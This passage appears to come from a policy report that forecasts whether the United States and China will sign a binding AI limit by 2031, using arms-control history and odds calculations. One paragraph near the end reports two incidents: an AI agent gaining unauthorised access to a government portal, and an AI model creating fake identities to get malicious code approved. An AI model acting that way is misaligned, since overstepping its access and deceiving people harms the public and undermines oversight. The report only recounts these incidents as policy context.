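The first argument is strong against limits on what AI does, but weaker against a cap on large training runs. Such a cap would restrict industrial sites that use as much power as a small town, whatever the model was for. Dodge and Hochberg instead propose denying China chips, chip-making equipment and cloud services, which also requires tracking hardware. They cite three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through the cloud. These leaks already weaken export controls, as they would a treaty. Export controls do have one practical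 advantage, since they need no inspectors inside China.

The prediction about cheating fits the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the West could not see. The Soviet Union also violated the ABM Treaty, but the United States spotted the illegal radar. A state that intends to cheat is therefore most dangerous where monitoring is weak. China's political system adds to this danger, since whistleblowers and journalists are less likely to expose a violation there than in the United States.

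Finke answers part of the objection by proposing a limit on training compute, which is at least measurable. But Finke assumes that states can verify the limit and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Neither assumption would persuade someone who expects China to cheat in secret.

Finke is more useful on how a cap should end. None of the earlier treaties Finke examined specified conditions that would show it had served its purpose. Finke recommends that the cap last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers could safely resume larger training runs. A fixed end date would also let companies prepare for a burst of training as soon as it passed.

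Fujimoto and Benz defend arms control for military AI but accept much of the case against pursuing it now. Inspectors could identify a banned missile by measuring its neutrons, but no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will not cause harm. They think it may be too early for formal limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. On this evidence, Dodge and Hochberg are largely right about automated research and autonomous weapons, but they overstate the case against a high cap on training runs.

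### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The analogy is weakest when it treats chips like uranium, because chips are not radioactive and so are harder to detect. A thief can also copy a stolen trained model almost for free, unlike a stolen bomb. The destruction of Hiroshima showed governments the danger of nuclear weapons, but they have no similar agreement about the risks of AI.

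Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can still be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, gives reasons to avoid plans that lock in one country's lead, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require AI to be very similar to nuclear weapons, but using a base rate does, because it assumes that the new case belongs with the old ones. Hatz's defence therefore gives a forecaster little reason to apply the rate of Cold War nuclear agreements directly to AI.

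### Placing the four limits

Large training runs most resemble the production of nuclear material. An American official wrote in 1967 that other countries could often locate nuclear facilities, but usually couldn't determine "what goes on in those facilities" without inspection. The same is true of large data centres. China might also fear revealing how little computing power it has, much as the Soviet Union feared revealing its small stockpile when it rejected a halt to production in 1964. AI is also far more integrated into other activities than nuclear technology is, so inspectors would learn more.

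Automated AI research falls in Vaynman and Volpe's worst category for arms control. An AI system that writes code for a new product looks much like one that writes code for its own successor, and an inspector would have to see a company's most valuable secrets to tell the difference. Germ weapons research, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not ban, posed a similar problem. A cap on compute might slow automated research indirectly, but it would not stop a laboratory from automating work on smaller models.

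The framework fits nuclear command badly. It implies that states can tolerate inspection of a specialised technology, but nuclear command holds some of the secrets a rival would most like to have. A limit on AI there would have to be a promise that nobody could check. That may be enough if neither government wants a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as with the 1963 promise to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

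Autonomous weapons are closer to military aircraft between the wars, which many states wanted and civilian factories could help produce. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in their worst category for arms control from 2006 onwards. A software update could remove the human operator from a drone without changing its appearance. The major powers also do not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

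| Condition | Large training runs | Automated AI research | AI in nuclear command | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival check compliance? | Fairly well for a high cap, poorly for a low one | Hardly | Hardly | Poorly |
| What would inspection reveal? | Computing capacity and training methods | Companies' most valuable research | Nuclear secrets | Weapon software and tactics |
| Military and economic value | Very high | Very high | High for advice, low for the launch decision | High, mainly military |
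| Stage of deployment | In use, with larger runs to come | In use and growing | Support systems under development | Some in use |
| Gap between the leaders | About seven months | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Actors needed | Few now, more as compute needs fall | Few now, probably more later | Two to begin with | Many |
| Pace of change | Very fast | Very fast | Probably slower | Fast |
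| Closest historical case | Halt to making nuclear material, rejected in 1964 | Germ weapons research, left out of the 1972 ban | Nuclear weapons in orbit, banned in 1963–67 | Military aircraft between the wars, never limited |

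## Forecasting an AI agreement between the United States and China

The United States and China have roughly a 13% chance of signing a binding limit on AI by the end of 2031, and about a 3% chance of signing one with inspections. Both figures are illustrative and depend on several judgements. Making every one of those judgements differently could lower the 13% to 1% or raise it to 43%.

"An AI agreement" could mean any of four events, each more demanding than the last:

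| Level | Event | Record up to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dialogue or incident channel | Talks in Geneva in May 2024; a new dialogue and an incident channel agreed in September 2026 |
| 2 | A joint statement of principle | Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 |
| 3 | A binding limit without inspection | None |
| 4 | A binding limit with cooperative monitoring | None |

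The two governments have already reached agreements at the first two levels. It is harder to forecast whether they will go further.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Washington and Beijing agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas the United States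 saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so it counts as a joint statement of principle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

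Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the United States and China held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after the Geneva talks. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but was unlikely to solve any major problem.

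The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments then scheduled a second session for November. Bessent, the American treasury secretary, promised on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. But neither his account of the summit nor the Chinese one mentions a separate session, so it isn't clear that the November session took place as planned.

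The Treasury's role is unusual for arms control. It gives the dialogue a senior sponsor who often meets Chinese officials, which the Geneva talks lacked. It also ties AI to a trade relationship that could break down for reasons unrelated to AI. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, ABC News reported.

### What each government has put in writing

The American and Chinese texts from September are almost the same. Both texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The difference in what they call the technology is more interesting. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House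 announced that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI throughout.

The meaning of "superintelligence" would matter little if the two governments only meant to talk, but a treaty would need a shared definition. The word usually means a system far more capable than any human, while the White House uses it for AI in general. A ban based on the White House's meaning would cover every chatbot, while one based on the usual meaning might restrict nothing that either country admits to having.

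The incident channel is just as loosely defined. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1963 hotline didn't need such definitions because leaders could use it for anything, but a channel for AI incidents does. A company may not know for days whether it has had an accident, a theft or an attack, and a government may not want to admit to any of them.

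The gap between the two accounts is wider for Shenzhen. On 20 November 2026, the day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, in which both sides agreed only that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own targets during a battle would violate the first version but probably not the second.

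Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains neither version. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a longer account in Chinese from the same agency, uses the term "superintelligence" only when describing Trump's remarks, where it is listed with farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation.

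On the available evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than the Lima statement, although it covers far more. One government has described it, and the other has published something vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how it would work by 28 November. The understanding falls just short of level 2, which it would reach if both governments published the same words.

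China also differs from the United States on where to negotiate. In September its foreign ministry said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen summit, a ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to closed and exclusive groups when asked about an American pact with nine countries on AI supply chains (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). China might therefore propose a limit in the form of a UN treaty. If both countries signed it, it would still count as an agreement between them, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty did for the superpowers.

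### Two starting points that disagree

During the Cold War, both superpowers signed a new limit on weapons in six of nine five-year windows (67%). A forecaster could start from that rate, since the United States and China are also great-power rivals.

The United States and China have a much worse record. They signed no binding bilateral limit on weapons in 2011–15, 2016–20 or 2021–25, though they did agree on some lesser measures. In November 2014 their defence ministries signed two confidence-building memorandums, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. In September 2015 Obama and Xi made a political promise that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies.

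Including multilateral treaties makes no difference. The closest case is the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports but doesn't limit the weapons a country may keep. The United States signed it in 2013 and announced in 2019 that it would not ratify it, a year before China joined.

With no successes in three windows, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 20%. Three windows are very little evidence, so the true rate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.6% to 60%.

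The 67% and the 20% differ partly because the superpowers' record includes the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, which banned things that neither side much wanted. Without those three, only four of nine windows (44%) contain a limit. The superpowers also signed nothing in their first twelve years of rivalry, and the US–China rivalry may be at a similar stage. For most of the Cold War, the superpowers bargained over nuclear arsenals that both had reason to cap, whereas China's arsenal is still much smaller than the American one and China refuses to discuss reductions.

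Chance could also explain part of the gap. If the true rate for the United States and China were 67%, three windows in a row without an agreement would happen only about 4% of the time. At a rate of 44%, this would happen 17% of the time. The US–China record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 67% for this pair, but not against 44%.

A reasonable compromise is to combine the two records. The superpowers had a limit in four of nine windows, and the United States and China had one in none of three, which makes four in twelve, or 33%. This replaces Laplace's two imaginary windows with nine real ones from another rivalry. It also treats an American–Soviet window as being as informative as an American–Chinese one, which gives the older record generous weight. A sensible range for the starting point is 20% to 44%, with 33% in the middle.

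### From any weapon to AI

All three figures are for a limit on any weapon. The chance of a limit that covers AI must be lower, but the record gives little basis for estimating how much lower. AI is the only military technology on which the two governments have agreed to hold a regular dialogue at cabinet level, so it is a much more likely subject than the average weapon. But the governments might instead sign an agreement on nuclear testing, space or missile launches. Halving the starting figure seems fair.

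The remaining steps adjust the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 17% is odds of about 0.2, or one to five. A forecaster can multiply the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence without the probability ever passing 100%.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any binding limit in five years | 20% | 33% | 44% |
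| Chance that it covers AI (half) | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| The same, as odds | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Compliance is harder to check (× ½) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Leading companies want limits (× 1.5) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Final chance | 8% | 13% | 18% |

The factor of one half for checking compliance comes partly from Vaynman and Volpe's 29 episodes. Military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart in all seven episodes without an agreement, but in only four of the 22 with one. Taken literally, these counts mean multiplying the odds of an agreement by 4/22, or 0.18, when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart. That is too low for AI, because many of the episodes don't involve great-power rivals and because satellites could help to check a high cap on training runs. One half is a guess between 0.18 and no adjustment.

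AI is dual-use, inspectors would see valuable secrets, and the technology changes quickly enough that a state may detect cheating too late. These are largely the same problem, because in each case the two sides would struggle to check each other without unacceptable drawbacks. Halving the odds for each would count that problem three times and lower the estimate from 13% to 4%.

The table also makes no deduction for how badly both countries want AI, because leaving out the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties already accounts for this. The rest of the superpower record is mostly limits on weapons that at least one side valued. A forecaster who started from the full 67%, which includes those three treaties, would need to make the deduction.

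The forecast also includes no adjustment for parity, because a close race could make an agreement more or less likely. It is also unclear how close the race is. Chinese models are months behind American ones, but Bessent told CNBC that on chips China was probably "many years behind". If Chinese leaders share his view, they might want a cap on computing power because it would hold back the United States, or they might fear that it would make their own shortage permanent.

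### Adding inspections

Two of the superpowers' nine windows contained a limit with inspection on their own territory. Adding the three US–China windows, which contained no such limit, gives two in twelve, or 17%. Half of that is 8%, or odds of 0.09.

The need to check compliance lowers the odds more here, because inspections would reveal more secrets than satellites do. Dividing the odds by three instead of two leaves 0.03, or a 3% chance. This estimate includes no increase for company support, because a company that wants its rivals slowed down may still not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

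The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty is a weak example of inspection. Excluding it leaves one qualifying window in twelve, and the same steps then give a probability of just over 1%. Starting from the superpowers' record alone gives 4%. A treaty that required only exchanges of data would be somewhat more likely than any of these figures suggest.

Laplace's rule applied to the US–China pair is not useful for this estimate. It again gives 20%, because the two countries have signed neither inspected nor uninspected limits. Three windows without success are too few to distinguish an unlikely event from a nearly impossible one, so the result depends mostly on the rule's starting assumption.

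The 13% includes the 3%, so a little under a quarter of binding AI limits would come with inspections, compared with five of the superpowers' 17 limits (29%).

### How far other choices move the result

Each row below changes one assumption in the middle column and leaves the others alone, except where it states otherwise.

| Change | Chance of a binding limit |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Start from the superpowers' full 67%, with no deduction for AI's value | 27% |
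| A limit has a three-quarters chance of covering AI | 20% |
| A limit has a one-quarter chance of covering AI | 6% |
| Start from the 8% rate for a single technology, in place of the first two steps | 6% |
| Use Vaynman and Volpe's ratio of 0.18 for checking | 5% |
| No increase for company support | 9% |
| Count limits that cost neither side much, with no further adjustments | 25% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the forecast. The easiest binding limit to imagine is a legal version of the Lima statement, in which both countries undertake never to let a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon. They could not check each other's compliance, but neither seems to want a machine to make that decision. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also began as a political promise and became a treaty. A forecaster who would count such a promise should put the three easy treaties back into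 the record, which gives six windows in twelve, or 50%. Halving that gives 25%, and there is little reason to lower it further because of problems with checking. This would be a real agreement, but it would not slow a race to build more capable models.

The pessimistic assumptions (the US–China record alone, a one-quarter chance of covering AI, the 0.18 ratio and no increase for company support) give a forecast of 1%. The optimistic ones (a starting point of 44%, a three-quarters chance of covering AI and no deduction for checking) give 43%. Almost nobody would accept every assumption behind either figure, but it is hard to justify a forecast above 50% from this record.

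### Checking the estimate against other forecasts

The 2023 forecast that averaged five reference classes gave a 40% chance of serious negotiations and a range of two to eight years for the waiting time. If the waiting time follows a lognormal curve (one with a long tail of slow cases) that matches this range, about 70% of deals would arrive within five years. Multiplying that by the 40% chance of serious negotiations gives a 28% chance of a deal in that time.

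That 28% still assumes widespread alarm and a hard push for a deal. If there is an even chance that these conditions hold at the start of 2027, and almost no chance of a deal otherwise, the figure falls to 14%. This is close to the 13% partly by luck, since the even chance is also a guess. The 2023 forecast also didn't require a formal treaty, so it covers some informal deals that the 13% leaves out.

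Estimating the chance stage by stage gives a similar answer. About three-quarters of the superpowers' formal talks ended in a treaty, and half of the successful talks took no more than about four years. If there is a 30% chance that the United States and China open formal talks on an AI limit by the end of 2027, the chance that they sign a treaty by the end of 2031 is 30% × 75% × 50%, or about 11%, plus a little for talks that start later and move fast. The current dialogue doesn't count as formal talks, because its agreed purpose is to "exchange views".

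Questions on forecasting platforms can be compared with these numbers only if their rules specify the level of agreement. A question about whether the countries will reach "an agreement on AI" could resolve as yes because of the September 2026 texts. A question about a binding limit could ask, "Will the United States and China both sign, by 31 December 2031, a legally binding text that limits the training, testing or deployment of AI systems?" A level 4 question would also require the text to give each side, or an international body, a right to inspections or data. A panel of experts could give 60% to the vague question and 10% to the precise one without contradiction.

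### Reasons to depart from the record

AI is improving faster than any weapon in the historical sample did, which could make an agreement more or less likely. Fast progress may frighten leaders into acting, but it also makes a cap on computing go out of date during the years that talks usually take. The superpower record doesn't show which effect is larger, so the calculation doesn't adjust the odds for the speed of progress.

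Support from companies is a better reason to raise the estimates, and those in the table are higher because of it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all called in September 2026 for stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. Amodei argued that this would need cooperation between the United States and China, though he also wanted to stop China from becoming the dominant AI power. Few makers of a strategic technology have asked governments to restrain it. The nearest precedent is the chemical industry's support for the chemical weapons ban, but those companies gave up very little business.

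The increase is small because each government at first concluded that the proposal favoured the other. Trump called fears about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the language has since become less hostile, especially in Beijing. But Trump still told reporters at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

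American policy since then fits that reluctance. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These steps show that Washington now relies on denying China the hardware, and Brookings lists the link between the dialogue and chip controls among the issues the two sides haven't settled. They could still reach an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles while they negotiated over them.

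Frightening incidents are a weaker reason to expect a treaty, because limits on weapons were no more common in the year after a superpower crisis than at other times. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities to persuade people to approve malicious code. Such events probably did help to produce the incident channel, much as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline.

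Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Hearings could pressure the administration, and laws that required American companies to report large training runs would give negotiators a starting point. But Congress can't make a president negotiate, and signing a limit depends on Trump until January 2029. The midterms therefore make more American regulation likely, but a treaty only slightly more likely than before.

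The two-thirds vote required in the Senate affects what happens after a treaty is signed. It can also discourage a president from signing one, but the historical record already reflects that effect because every American president in the Cold War faced the same rule. A 1961 law also lets Congress approve an arms limit by ordinary legislation instead of as a treaty, as it did with the SALT I agreement in 1972. A bill needs a majority in each house, though in practice opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes out of 100. Either way, an AI limit would need support from both parties.

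The delay between signature and entry into force nearly halves the forecast. The median delay for the superpowers' 17 agreements was about 20 months, counting the two that never took effect as the longest waits. If the United States and China are equally likely to sign at any point in the five years, and the delay follows the superpowers' pattern, a limit signed in that period would have about a 54% chance of being in force by the end of it. A 13% chance of signature therefore implies a 7% chance of a limit that legally binds both countries by the end of 2031.

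### Events that should change the estimate

The most useful signs are changes in what the two governments are willing to negotiate.

| Event | Effect on the chance of a binding limit by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| Both governments announce formal talks on a limit in 2027 | Large rise, to nearly 40% |
| One drops a demand that has blocked a limit | Rise, if talks are under way |
| Washington offers to ease chip controls in return for a cap | Rise, since China would gain something it wants |
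| Experts from both countries jointly test ways to monitor data centres | Small rise overall, larger for an inspected limit |
| Both publish the same words on humans and military AI | Small rise, mostly for limits that cost little |
| Both define the incidents they must report, then use the channel | Small rise |
| A serious AI accident, with no change in either side's position | Little change |
| China or the United States suspends the dialogue | Fall, to about 7% |
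| No formal talks by the end of 2028 | Fall, to about 5% |

The figure of nearly 40% is the product of the earlier success rate and timing estimate (75% × 50%), with no deduction for AI's special difficulties. The 7% comes from halving the odds. The 5% is a judgement based on the three years that would remain, in which only a fast negotiation could finish.

A suspension of the dialogue is a real possibility. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 over Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. The dialogue is also part of the trade talks, so a trade dispute could end it. It will face a later test in January 2029, when a new American president takes office, because the Geneva talks did not survive a change of administration.

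Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that they will probably settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce there. If the meeting produces nothing on AI, the estimate should hardly change, because three summits in seven months have already produced a dialogue, a channel and an understanding that only one side has described. A joint text on military AI should change the estimate more, and a date for talks on an actual limit should change it most.
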